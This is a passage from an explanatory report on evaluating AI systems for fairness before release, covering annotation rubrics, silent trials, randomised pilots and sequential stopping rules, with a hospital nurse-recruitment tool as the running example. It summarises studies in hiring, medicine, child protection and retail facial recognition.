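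An overall average can hide poor results for a small group, so the hospital could adapt NIST's method by scoring each group separately and reporting the worst score and the largest gap between groups. The hospital would have to decide what gap is acceptable, because NIST does not set thresholds for its evaluations, according to its *ARIA Program Companion Document*.

In September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of an evaluation in this style for a single application.

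### Testing for representational harm

Benchmarks are poor at detecting representational harm, so people have to read what the system writes. Suppose the recruitment tool summarises each CV in a paragraph, and the hospital wants to know whether these summaries demean nurses who have taken a career break.

The prompts should come from expected use. Transcripts of field tests are a good source because they contain the abbreviations and impatient phrasing that recruiters really use. Testers can then make matched versions of the CVs that differ only in the name or in whether there is a career break.

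Testers need many outputs for each prompt, because a model may write something different every time. If 1% of summaries are demeaning, a tester who reads 20 has only an 18% chance of seeing one. Reading 300 raises the chance to 95%. Finding none in 300 means only that the true rate is probably below about 1%, which could still mean 20 demeaning summaries a year at a hospital with 2,000 applicants. As with the bedtime stories, some harms are visible only as a pattern, so testers have to count words or themes across matched outputs, for example how often the tool describes women as caring and men as skilled.

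Readers also need a written rubric. Briggs and colleagues recommend turning each question into a statement that an annotator can mark as true or false. For the hospital, these might include:

- The summary presents a career break as a lack of commitment.
- The summary refers to the applicant's family, although the CV does not.
- The summary treats a foreign qualification as inferior without giving a reason.

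Each statement in the rubric should come with an example that fits and one that doesn't, because annotators asked only "Is this demeaning?" would each have to invent a definition. Annotators also need space for comments, since a rubric can only cover harms that someone foresaw. Yes-or-no answers count a mild slight and a slur equally unless a separate statement covers severity.

Some annotators should come from the group concerned, here nurses who have returned from a career break, because they may recognise an insult that others miss. The hospital needs several of them, since one nurse cannot speak for all. It should also include people from outside the group, to find out whether the two groups see the text differently. Annotators should not know which version of the tool wrote a summary. They may have to read a lot of unpleasant text, so the hospital should warn them, pay them and let them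 stop.

#### When annotators disagree

Annotators struggle even with fairly concrete questions. When NIST asked uncalibrated annotators whether an application had broken its rules, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not decide in another 111 cases (15%). To calibrate, annotators usually practise on shared examples until they interpret the questions the same way. In NIST's smaller set of calibrated answers, 18% were yes, compared with 29% of the definite answers in the uncalibrated set. The two sets may cover different dialogues, so calibration may not explain the whole difference.

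A high rate of agreement can be misleading if the harm is rare. Two annotators who each mark 5% of summaries as demeaning, entirely at random, will agree 90.5% of the time, because both usually answer no. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two actually agree on 95% of summaries, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about 0.47. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

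Testers should then find out why annotators disagree. If someone overlooked a sentence or misunderstood the rubric, another round of practice may fix the problem. But if the annotators understand the text the same way and still disagree about whether it is demeaning, testers should report the disagreement as a result. Amironesei's *The Role of Annotation in ARIA* likewise describes accounting for assessors' subjectivity as an aim of the programme.

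A majority vote would hide such a result. Suppose five people read the same summaries: two nurses who have taken a career break and three recruiters who haven't. If both nurses find a summary demeaning and none of the recruiters do, the vote is three to two that nothing is wrong. The hospital should report the two groups' answers separately. It could also decide in advance that a summary fails if at least half of the returning nurses call it demeaning, whatever the others think. The test plan needs to define "demeaning" anyway, because one of its stop rules halts the pilot if a demeaning summary reaches a recruiter.

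### What people do with biased advice

The designs so far examine the tool and its users' experience of it. Researchers have to vary the tool's advice to find out whether biased advice leads to biased decisions. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) did this for hiring in *No Thoughts Just AI*.

Wilson and colleagues analysed the decisions of 528 people recruited online in the United States. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés, and then chose three candidates to interview. Two qualified candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded rounds in which participants chose him. With four qualified candidates for three places, nearly every valid choice favoured one group by two to one.

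Participants made their first choice without advice. In the other three rounds, they received even-handed, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations, in random order. The researchers simulated the recommendations and based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked résumés. They reversed the direction of the bias for some participants.

The table shows how often the advice favoured White candidates, and how often participants chose more White candidates than others, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model. It covers eight well-paid and eight poorly paid occupations.

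| Advice | Well-paid jobs: advice | Well-paid jobs: participants | Poorly paid jobs: advice | Poorly paid jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

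People followed biased advice in both directions. Their choices differed significantly from the advice only when the bias was severe rather than moderate, and even then they followed the advice about 85% to 90% of the time.

Biased advice still swayed participants who called it poor. Among them, severe bias against White candidates for well-paid jobs reduced the probability of a mostly White choice by 44.6 percentage points, compared with no advice. Participants who said the advice was unimportant to them resisted severe bias only when it matched the stereotype of White people in high-status jobs and others in low-status jobs. Their choices moved by an average of 4 points in that case, but by 49.3 points when the bias went against the stereotype. They may have recognised the bias only when it was a familiar prejudice.

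The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) interprets the 90% figure as a sign that people may notice severe bias but not enough to overcome it. The figure alone cannot show this, because some participants would have gone against the advice anyway, out of haste or their own preferences.

The experiment also made the software's advice easy to follow, because the four qualified candidates had similar work histories and participants lost nothing by letting the software break the tie. The software never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the study cannot show whether people would have accepted a plainly bad recommendation. But recruiters often have to choose between similar candidates near a cut-off, as participants did here.

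### Human review as a safeguard

The experiment is a strong reason not to assume that human review protects against a biased tool, although organisations often present it that way. Participants who were even-handed on their own made biased decisions when the advice was biased, even though they could have overruled it at any time. Doctors in the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied also did little to correct a biased risk score.

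Wilson and colleagues, however, describe earlier studies of hiring as inconsistent on whether people amplify or reduce a system's bias. One of these studies, by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, involved German and Turkish candidates and found that people relied less on advice when they noticed it was biased. Wilson and colleagues recommend testing the person and the system together rather than removing people from the process, since people can take responsibility for a decision and adapt to unusual cases.

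The paper also reports some promise in training. In half of the design, participants took an implicit association test before the hiring task, quickly sorting words and pictures linked to race and status. Choices that went against stereotypes were up to about 13 points more common when the test came first. This is weak evidence, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant and participants' scores on the test did not predict their decisions. The shift also applied to participants' choices in general, so it does not show that training helped them resist biased advice in particular.

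The hospital can plant errors to test its safeguard, the recruiters' review of the tool's rankings. It would give recruiters invented applications in which the tool has ranked some clearly suitable nurses too low, and count how many of these errors they correct. In this example, the errors affect group B twice as often.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable nurses the tool wrongly ranked low | 20 | 40 |
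| Rescued by recruiters | 10 | 8 |
| Still rejected | 10 | 32 |

Human review has reduced the number of mistakes from 60 to 42, but group B now suffers more than three times as many mistakes as group A, up from twice as many. The hospital should therefore report rescue rates (the share of the tool's mistakes that recruiters correct) separately for each group. A single rate for how often recruiters overrule the tool would not show this gap, and would also count cases where they were wrong to overrule it.

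The design should include a round without advice, to measure the baseline process, and a round with deliberately skewed advice, to measure how far recruiters would follow a faulty tool. It also needs enough recruiters, because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. If ten recruiters judge 40 CVs each, and any two decisions by the same recruiter have a correlation of 0.05, the 400 decisions provide only as much information about the average recruiter as about 136 independent decisions would (400 ÷ (1 + 39 × 0.05)). Having every recruiter work both with and without advice cancels out differences in strictness, but it cannot show how recruiters outside the sample would behave.

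If recruiters fail the test, the hospital could have them judge a CV before they see its ranking, or make them read a random sample of low-ranked CVs. The hospital would need to test either change too.

### The limits of recruited testers

Organisations often recruit the testers who are easiest to find. NORC's *THIA Red-Teaming Summary* (2026) describes tests of an AI assistant for people who care for older adults. NORC chose five of its own staff as testers for their varied perspectives. Five colleagues can find real faults, but they are unlikely to include a carer who speaks little English or has never used a chatbot. A test report should therefore give the number of testers from each relevant group and explain how the organisation recruited them.

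Online recruitment produces larger samples but leaves out different people. Participants in the hiring experiment had to speak fluent English. Few people who struggle with websites take part in paid online studies, so those who find a system unusable are missing from the test that should detect the problem. The hospital may have to approach them directly, such as through an association of blind nurses, and let them use their own screen readers.

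The participants were not a sample of professional recruiters either. Wilson and colleagues found no sign that hiring experience changed people's decisions, but they recommend further studies with professionals. Researchers have few alternatives to such experiments because real hiring data is almost impossible to get, according to Aylin Caliskan, the study's senior author.

How carefully people read CVs also depends on what is at stake for them. A recruiter who will have to work with the new nurse may read more carefully than a study participant paid $8.65 for 25 minutes, but she may read less carefully if she has 200 other CVs to get through that afternoon. People also behave differently when they know what a test is about, so the researchers told participants only that they were studying whether AI recommendations resembled human ones and saved time. The hospital will find it harder to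 hide the purpose of a test from staff who helped to write its test plan.

Even a "field test" can be less realistic than the name suggests. Briggs and colleagues use the term for tests with no stand-ins for the actual users or setting, while Schwartz and colleagues planned to study people in "quasi-real world conditions". A test with the hospital's own recruiters would meet the stricter definition only if they worked at their usual desks with their usual interruptions. A short session would still miss habits that take months to form. In a half-hour test, a recruiter may open every CV, including those she would skip after the tool had seemed right for six months.

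## Before release: silent trials on live cases

A silent trial, which some researchers call a shadow trial, runs the system on live cases but hides its output from the people making the decisions. They keep using the baseline process, so a faulty score affects nobody.

Live cases include situations the testers didn't think to invent. The mix of applicants matches the hospital's real one, and some have diplomas nobody there has seen before. All the CVs pass through the hospital's own upload form, which may shrink scanned pages or garble accented letters.

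### A fault that only live cases exposed

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which ones have an obstruction that will need surgery. Its performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above a randomly chosen unobstructed one. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on images held back from the original data. On live cases between August and December 2020, it was 0.50, no better than chance, and at the planned cut-off the model flagged every kidney.

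The team first suspected the mix of patients, who were younger than those in the original data (35 weeks on average, compared with 61). But giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and saving the new ones as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85. The team then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on later cases, where the AUROC reached 0.91.

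This model failed for everyone, which made the fault easy to notice. A similar fault could affect only one group. For example, if nurses trained abroad mostly send scanned diplomas and the tool reads scans badly, its average accuracy may hardly change.

### Running the trial

1. Freeze the version, including the instructions, settings and cut-off score. If a fault forces a change, start again with new cases, as the Toronto team did. A tool repaired with the help of certain cases will look good on those cases.
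2. Hide the output. A list of applicants sorted by the tool's score gives the output away even if the score itself is invisible.
3. Log every case, including the data as the tool received them, the output and any failure. A CV that the tool cannot read is a result. Dropping unreadable CVs from the analysis could remove the very applicants whom the tool harms.
4. Record what the recruiters decide about the same applicants. The hospital can then compare the tool with the baseline process case by case, which is more precise than comparing this year with last year.
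5. Obtain outcomes from reviewers who can see neither the score nor the recruiters' decision. Mix recommended and unrecommended applicants in each batch, or reviewers will guess which they are reading.
6. Compare groups by the measure in the test plan, for the tool and for the recruiters.

The number of usable outcomes in the smallest group should determine how long the trial lasts. In three months, the hospital would see only about 25 applicants from a group that makes up 5% of the total. A longer trial also covers more seasons and staff changes. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial that covered 1,052 admissions over six months at a children's hospital. It gives results for each month, so a decline would have been visible.

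### When nobody knows the right answer

Testers can count mistakes only in cases where someone finds out the right answer. If they check only the cases that the system flagged, because there are fewer of them, they will miss the cases that it should have flagged but didn't.

Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups apply during the trial, and the tool recommends 200 from each for interview. Experienced nurses review these 400 applications and judge 40 in each group unsuitable. The selection rate and the false discovery rate are both 20% for each group, so the tool looks fair. But nobody has reviewed the other 1,600 applications, so the hospital doesn't know how many suitable nurses the tool passed over and cannot calculate the false positive rate for either group.

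The reviewers therefore also read a random sample of 100 applications from each group that the tool did not recommend. They find 5 suitable nurses in group A's sample and 20 in group B's. Each sample covers one-eighth of the group's unrecommended applications, so the tool probably missed about 40 suitable nurses in group A and 160 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended and suitable | 160 | 160 |
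| Recommended but unsuitable | 40 | 40 |
| Not recommended | 800 | 800 |
| Suitable nurses in a random 100 of these | 5 | 20 |
| Estimated suitable nurses in all 800 | 40 | 160 |
| False discovery rate | 40/200 = 20% | 40/200 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 40/800 = 5% | 40/680 = 6% |
| Share of suitable nurses missed | 40/200 = 20% | 160/320 = 50% |

The tool misses an estimated half of the suitable nurses in group B and a fifth of those in group A. The samples are small, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 39% to 59% for group B and 8% to 36% for group A, but the gap is clear. If "suitable" means meeting the written requirements, the planned measure is 50% for group B and 80% for group A, and the ratio between them is below the four-fifths limit.

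Reviewers can find more of the missed nurses by concentrating on applications just below the cut-off. For example, they could read half of the 200 applications nearest to it and one in twelve of the other 600. A suitable nurse from the first set then counts as two, and one from the second as twelve. The choice within each set must still be random.

Waiting for real outcomes is not a full substitute for this review, since only the nurses the hospital hires will have a supervisor's rating.

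The existing process can also change the outcomes used to judge the model. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a silent trial of a model meant to direct rental assistance to people at risk of homelessness. In September 2022, the model produced a list of 100 people, and 22 of them used homelessness services over the following year. But 12 of the 100 received rental assistance through the existing process. If the assistance kept some of them housed, the model's predictions for them may have been correct but would be counted as errors. If the existing process helps one group more than another, the model will look less accurate for the group that got more help.

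Sometimes the recorded outcome is a decision by staff. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery, and they acknowledge that surgery depends partly on surgeons' judgement and patients' preferences. If surgeons operated too rarely on some group of children, a model whose predictions matched their decisions would pass the trial.

### A silent trial with results by group

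*P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial in paediatric intensive care at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Every half hour, a model used electronic health records to estimate each patient's risk of a critical event, such as a cardiac arrest. The trial lasted from 7 January to 7 April 2026 and covered 1,005 patients, 62 of whom had a total of 99 critical events. The team had fixed the alert threshold in advance, and staff saw no alerts.

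The model warned of 73% of the events between 1 and 24 hours in advance, compared with 39% for the hospital's existing automated tool and 23% for the staff's twice-daily meetings. Tweedy and colleagues also compared this percentage across groups, which is a suitable measure because the main harm is a missed emergency.

| Patients | Events detected | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| White | 83% | 72–93% |
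| Black | 57% | 33–81% |
| Other races | 69% | 50–85% |
| Male | 72% | 60–83% |
| Female | 73% | 59–88% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 77% | 59–95% |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 72% | 61–82% |
| Private insurance | 76% | 63–87% |
| Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) | 71% | 58–83% |

The trial was too small to support the paper's claim that the model "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups", which rests on the lack of statistically significant differences. The model missed 43% of the events among Black patients and 17% of those among White patients. This difference had a p-value of 0.07, and the two confidence intervals are compatible with anything from no gap to a gap of about 50 percentage points. To detect a gap of 26 points with 80% power, the trial needed about 45 events in each group, but only 15 Black patients had any event.

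The result does not prove bias either. Tweedy and colleagues made five such comparisons, and even if the model treated everyone alike, at least one would produce a p-value of 0.07 or lower by chance about 30% of the time. The test also treated events as independent, although some patients had several. The discussion is more careful than the results section. It says that the small number of events limits definitive conclusions and calls for more fairness testing over a longer period.

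The Toronto trial has the same weakness. Kwong and colleagues reported that their final model detected 100% of obstructed kidneys in girls and 97% in boys, and cited this as support for its safety. But the figure for girls comes from six ultrasound examinations, and six successes out of six are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 54%.

Such results would be easier to act on if a minimum performance level were set in advance. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a systematic review from September 2026, recommends setting one for each group before the test and withholding the system from any group for which it falls short. Only one of the studies reviewed reported performance by group in the recommended way, and none had set a minimum.

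However, withholding the system is not always fairer. The Philadelphia model detected 57% of events among Black patients, whereas the existing tool detected 39% among all patients. If the existing tool does no better for Black patients than for others, Black patients could gain from the new model even though White patients gain more. To decide whether to release the model, the hospital needs the existing tool's results for each group.

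### Medicine's uneven experience

Medicine has the most experience with silent trials, but no formal guidelines for running them. In *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) found 891 articles published from 2015 to 2025 and judged that 75 described such trials. Those 75 articles differed widely in what they called a silent trial, the reasons for running one and what they reported.

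The studies focused almost entirely on technical measures such as AUROC. Far fewer studies checked the output against what was true of the patients in the clinic, and the thoroughness of those checks varied greatly. The articles also contained relatively little about consulting the people affected or how staff would work with the tool. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Lana Tikhomirov adds that some trials used measures with no clinical use.

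This makes it hard to learn from other hospitals' trials. If one hospital checks only its flagged patients and another checks a random sample of everyone, their results are not comparable, even if both call it a silent trial. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, likewise call the evidence from this phase "conceptually unsettled". Their broader review of how medical AI performs after development found little direct evidence from live use, most of it from high-income settings.

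The review by Tikhomirov and colleagues is part of the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), an international project that is writing guidance for silent trials. Melissa McCradden, who leads the project, helped run the Toronto trial. In *Project CANAIRI takes flight* (2025), published by the Australian Institute for Machine Learning, she argues that a silent trial lets a hospital test a tool on its own system and data before the tool affects its operations. Hospitals need this local test because a tool that works in one hospital may fail in another.

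McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) list further uses of silent trials in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, such as choosing risk thresholds and checking that the tool fits into staff's work. They say hospitals neglect some uses, including local fairness assessments. CANAIRI prefers to call this wider exercise, which also covers human factors, costs and legal questions, a "translational trial". According to AIML's *Project CANAIRI*, McCradden came to see the silent trial in Toronto as an "algorithm graveyard", where unworkable models fail before they reach patients.

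McCradden wants silent trials to become mandatory in medicine. The argument is based mostly on failures like the one in Toronto and on the low risk of looking for them. Comparing hospitals that ran silent trials with hospitals that didn't would provide stronger evidence that the trials prevent harm. Even so, a hospital that skips the trial would find a file-format fault only after the tool had begun to influence treatment.

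#### How many authorised devices have a registered trial

American regulators authorise most AI medical devices without requiring a new clinical trial, if the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence on every such device authorised up to 5 December 2025. They found registered clinical trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%). Radiology accounted for 1,059 devices but only three of the trials.

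Nine of the 34 trials reported results by subgroup. Five did so by sex, four by age, three by race or ethnicity, and none by language. Three trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. The abstract describes all 34 trials as prospective, meaning they followed patients forward in time, but the paper's breakdown of trial designs lists four as retrospective.

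These figures count registered trials, not silent trials. Many silent trials may go unregistered, and the search relied on trial numbers in the regulator's summaries, so it could have missed studies that a maker or hospital ran privately. The 2.5% is therefore a lower bound on the share of devices that anyone has tested prospectively. But hospitals can't consult private studies, so to learn how most of these devices treat different groups, a hospital would have to run its own study.

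Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that devices be studied prospectively in at least 500 people around the time of authorisation. For rare events, 500 people would be too few to compare groups. The Philadelphia trial had twice as many patients, and it was still unclear from the results whether the model worked less well for Black patients.

### Consent and the cost of staying silent

The Philadelphia hospital's ethics board classed the trial as exempt and waived patients' consent. The usual argument for a waiver is that the output doesn't affect patients and that asking for consent could skew the sample, since patients who refuse may differ from those who agree. Patients may still object to an unproven system reading their records. Kwong and colleagues surveyed 44 patients and families, and 68% supported the use of AI in their care. Some of the others feared that it would replace contact with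 their doctor.

Even with a waiver, an organisation can tell people that a trial is under way and let them object. It also needs someone outside the project to judge whether the trial is as harmless as its sponsors believe. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Longo, Merone and colleagues, 2026) places ethics review at this stage, along with checks for bias between groups.

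Collecting outcomes can be more intrusive than running the system. The hospital can review unrecommended applicants by rereading their CVs, but a benefits office could have to investigate people whom neither the system nor the staff suspected. The office should use existing files where it can, and it should not penalize anyone for mistakes found only through the trial. Amsterdam also tested its welfare application model without consequences for applicants, although it never put the model into regular use.

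Hiding a correct prediction can also deprive someone of help. The homelessness model listed 17 people whom the existing process missed and who would have been offered assistance if officials had used the list. In Philadelphia, the hidden alerts came before many emergencies that the existing tool did not predict. Withholding them was defensible because nobody yet knew whether the alerts were reliable, and only about one in 25 was followed by a critical event within the next day. This justification weakens as evidence accumulates, so the test plan should state when the trial ends and what researchers must do if they notice that someone is in immediate danger.

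### What changes once people see the output

With 24 false alarms for every useful alert, staff in Philadelphia might start to ignore the model, and more readily for some patients than for others. A silent trial cannot measure this, because staff do not see the model's output. For the same reason, it cannot show whether recruiters would still choose suitable nurses whom the tool ranked too low. A decision experiment gives some indication of how people would respond, but the cases are invented and less is at stake.

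Recruiters may also read CVs more carefully than usual if they know that reviewers will check their decisions, which would make the tool look worse by comparison. The hospital could test for this by logging their decisions for a few weeks before announcing the trial, but it would have to consider whether staff should know about the logging.

Applicants have no reason to behave differently during a silent trial, since the tool cannot affect them. Once a hospital uses the tool openly, some will rewrite their CVs to suit it, and those with money for professional advice or friends who already work there will probably learn how first. Others may decide not to apply. A gap between groups that was small during the trial could then grow even if the tool stays the same.

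## Before release: limited pilots and the decision to release

In a pilot, applicants can lose an interview because of the tool, and both they and the recruiters can react to it. Their reactions can create gaps between groups that earlier tests could not have shown.

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,296 applicants for technology jobs in the United States. Some applicants only had to confirm that they were still interested, and 85% did. A second group had to take part in a live online interview, and 68% did. Others had to record their answers without an interviewer, and only 40% finished. Men and women were equally likely to confirm their interest, but women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to finish a recorded interview.

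Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool then scored the same interviews. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher in the AI's shortlists than in the recruiters'. So the recorded format discouraged women from completing applications, while the AI's scoring favoured those who did. An employer that counts only finished applications will miss the format's effect.

Recruiters also adapt to AI systems. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied an AI voice agent that interviewed applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Human recruiters still assessed every interview and made every hiring decision, but when the agent had held the interview, they gave less weight to interview scores and more to language test scores. An interview score one standard deviation higher was associated with an increase in the chance of an offer of 9.1 percentage points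 after a human-led interview and 4.4 points after an AI-led one. For the language test, the increases were 10.8 and 13.6 points. If a group does better in conversation than in written tests, a shift like this could reduce its members' chances of being hired, even though the AI agent does not assess applicants.

### Keeping the baseline process running

A pilot needs something to compare the tool with, and there are three common ways of arranging this.

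| Design | What the hospital would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after | Switch every department to the tool on one day and compare with earlier months | Anything else that changed at the time looks like an effect of the tool |
| Staggered start | Switch departments one after another, in random order | A hospital has few departments, and they differ in staff and applicants |
| Random assignment | Use the tool for a random half of cases and the baseline process for the rest | Recruiters may carry habits from one half to the other |

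In the last two designs, some recruiters use the tool while others still work without it. The invented figures below show why having both groups matters for fairness.

| Selection rate | Younger applicants | Older applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year, without the tool | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| During the pilot, without the tool | 22% | 15% | 7 points |
| During the pilot, with the tool | 22% | 17% | 5 points |

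Something other than the tool opened the gap, perhaps a run of vacancies for night shifts, and the tool narrowed it. A before-and-after comparison would make it look as if the tool had opened a gap of five points. The opposite mistake is just as possible, because a general improvement can hide the harm a tool does.

The drawback is that this requires more people. Detecting a difference between selection rates of 20% and 15% takes 900 people per group, but showing that the tool caused the gap, when the baseline process selects 20% of both groups, takes about 1,900 in each of four cells, or 7,600 in all. With 2,000 applicants a year, the hospital would have to pool its pilot with those of other hospitals.

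Competition for interview slots also distorts the comparison if both halves of a randomised pilot share the same slots, because an applicant whom the tool ranks too high takes a slot from someone in the other half. The hospital should therefore randomise whole vacancies or give each half its own slots. Randomising vacancies makes the sample less informative than its size suggests, as repeated decisions by one recruiter do.

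Comparison sites that don't use the tool also have to keep good records. Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket company, piloted live facial recognition in 25 stores in 2024 to spot people on a watchlist of past offenders. It planned to compare these stores with others that did not use the system. But according to Sagen's *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a critic's reading of the official inquiry, the comparison stores stopped reporting regularly and the study became a comparison over time.

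### Randomised pilots with results by group

The most informative recent example comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a 17-month trial covering 4,681 children in a Colorado county, where social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For a random half of families, the social workers could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child's removal to foster care. For the rest, they worked as before.

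Each family kept its original assignment if someone reported it again. Otherwise, families with many reports would eventually have ended up with a score, and the baseline group would have lost its most troubled families. Grimon and Mills compared families as assigned, whether or not workers looked at the score (workers noted it down in at least 73% of cases). Comparing only cases where workers used the tool would have mixed up its effect with their reasons for using it.

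The researchers measured outcomes with hospital records, which neither the agency nor the algorithm had produced. Children whose families had been assigned to the tool did slightly better (0.05 standard deviations) on a combined index of harm. Their injury admissions were 21% lower, though this difference was not quite statistically significant by itself (p = 0.07).

The estimates by group suggest that the tool reduced differences in harm across race, ethnicity, sex and income by 50% to 80%, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which came from an error in how a statistical command handled variable names. A hospital should have someone outside the project rerun the analysis before anyone relies on it.

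The sample included only 170 Black children. Without the tool, workers investigated Black children with below-median scores at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the rates were comparable. Some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so the size of the change is very uncertain, and Grimon and Mills could not rule out that some Black children came to more harm.

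*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, which randomised access to a similar score for 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. It found no evidence that access to the score widened racial disparities. Staff used the scores differently in the two trials. In Northampton, foster-care placements and services increased for the children with the highest predicted risk, whereas the Colorado workers did not investigate high-scoring children more often. A pilot in one agency therefore does not reliably predict what staff will do in another.

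The Colorado result also complicates the finding by Wilson and colleagues that people mostly follow biased advice. Their participants worked alone online for four minutes at a time. The social workers discussed each family in teams of about five, knew what information went into the score, and had practised on cases where they should disregard it. Any of these differences may have helped, though the trial did not test them separately.

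Jabarian and Henkel's experiment was much larger, randomising 67,056 applications, but it offers less evidence about groups. Job offers went to 9.73% of applicants interviewed by the AI agent, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by a human. Those hired after an AI interview were no less productive, according to a revised version of the paper (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026). Neither result is broken down by group.

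The evidence on discrimination comes from a survey that 14% of the invited applicants completed. Among respondents, 3.3% of those interviewed by the agent (62 of 1,880) felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a person (22 of 368). The paper gives the totals as 1,818 and 346, but those are the numbers who did not report discrimination. Chicago Booth reports that Jabarian takes the result as a sign that the agent avoided some of the biases found in other AI systems. The survey provides some evidence about how the interviews felt to applicants, but they cannot see how the firm treated anyone else, so it cannot replace a comparison of offers to men and women.

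In the same experiment, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical difficulties in 7% of cases. A fairness report should break down both figures by group, since the agent might fail more often for people with some accents or a speech impairment.

### Checking the results while the pilot runs

A hospital that waits until the end of a pilot to check the results may let a harm continue for months, but each additional check raises the chance of a false alarm. If the hospital tests for a gap five times at the 5% level, using only new data each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). If each test uses all the data collected so far, the results are correlated and the chance is about 14%, as Spotify's *What is a Peeking Problem?* explains.

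The usual correction for checking results repeatedly is to require stronger evidence at every check. Lakens's *Sequential Analysis* describes a version published by Pocock in 1977, which applies the same stricter significance level each time.

| Planned looks | Chance of a false alarm, testing at 5% each time | Level at each look that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 11% | 2.21% |
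| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | Nearly 20% | 1.07% |

The figures for ten looks at the data come from Klim McPherson's 1974 article. He also insisted that researchers fix the number and timing of the looks in advance, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

With five looks at the data, the difference between groups has to reach 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96. The maximum sample also grows by about 21%, according to course material from the University of Athens, so a pilot that needed 900 people per group may need about 1,090.

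Suppose that at the first look the tool has selected 40 of 200 applicants from group A and 25 of 200 from group B. The gap in selection rates is 2.03 standard errors. The hospital would halt the pilot under the ordinary rule but continue it under the corrected rule.

Continuing the pilot despite a real gap could do more harm than pausing it for a false alarm. If the true rates are 20% and 15%, the ordinary rule has a 26% chance of flagging the gap at this first look, and the corrected rule has only a 14% chance. For every 200 further applicants from group B, ten lose an interview. After a false alarm, the hospital may have to read CVs without the tool for two weeks.

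The hospital can use both rules. If a gap is significant at the ordinary 5% level, the hospital pauses the tool while someone reads the CVs behind it. It requires the corrected level before acting on a conclusion, such as reporting that the tool is biased or ending the pilot early because the tool has done well. A single severe event, such as a demeaning summary, still stops the pilot at once.

This leniency towards false alarms makes sense only if the baseline process is safe to return to. In Colorado, a pause would have taken away a tool that may have been preventing injuries. Where a pause could remove such protection, the plan should require stronger evidence before stopping and an equally prompt check on the group without the tool.

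### Protecting the people in the pilot

*Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*, from New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner, lists several safeguards used in the supermarket pilot. The system immediately deleted images that had no match. Staff could not add anyone under 18, or anyone they thought vulnerable, to a watchlist, and stores did not share their watchlists. Two trained employees had to verify each alert. During the pilot, the company raised the similarity needed for an alert from 90% to 92.5%.

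These measures prevented many errors but not all. Of 1,742 alerts, staff confirmed 1,208 as matches. On nine occasions they approached the wrong person, and on two of those occasions they asked the person to leave, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New Zealand privacy inquiry into supermarket use of facial recognition technology*. The real number may be higher. Sagen notes that for another 104 alerts in the inquiry report, the stores' notes did not make clear whether the person was a match or whether staff had approached them.

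The Office of the Privacy Commissioner could not be sure that the system was fair to Māori and Pacific people, because its developers were overseas and had not trained it on New Zealand's population. The pilot did little to settle this because, as Sagen notes, there were no records of the ethnicity or gender of the people affected by these failures. Asking someone for their ethnicity just after wrongly accusing them would be a bad idea, but a company can ask later, when it apologises.

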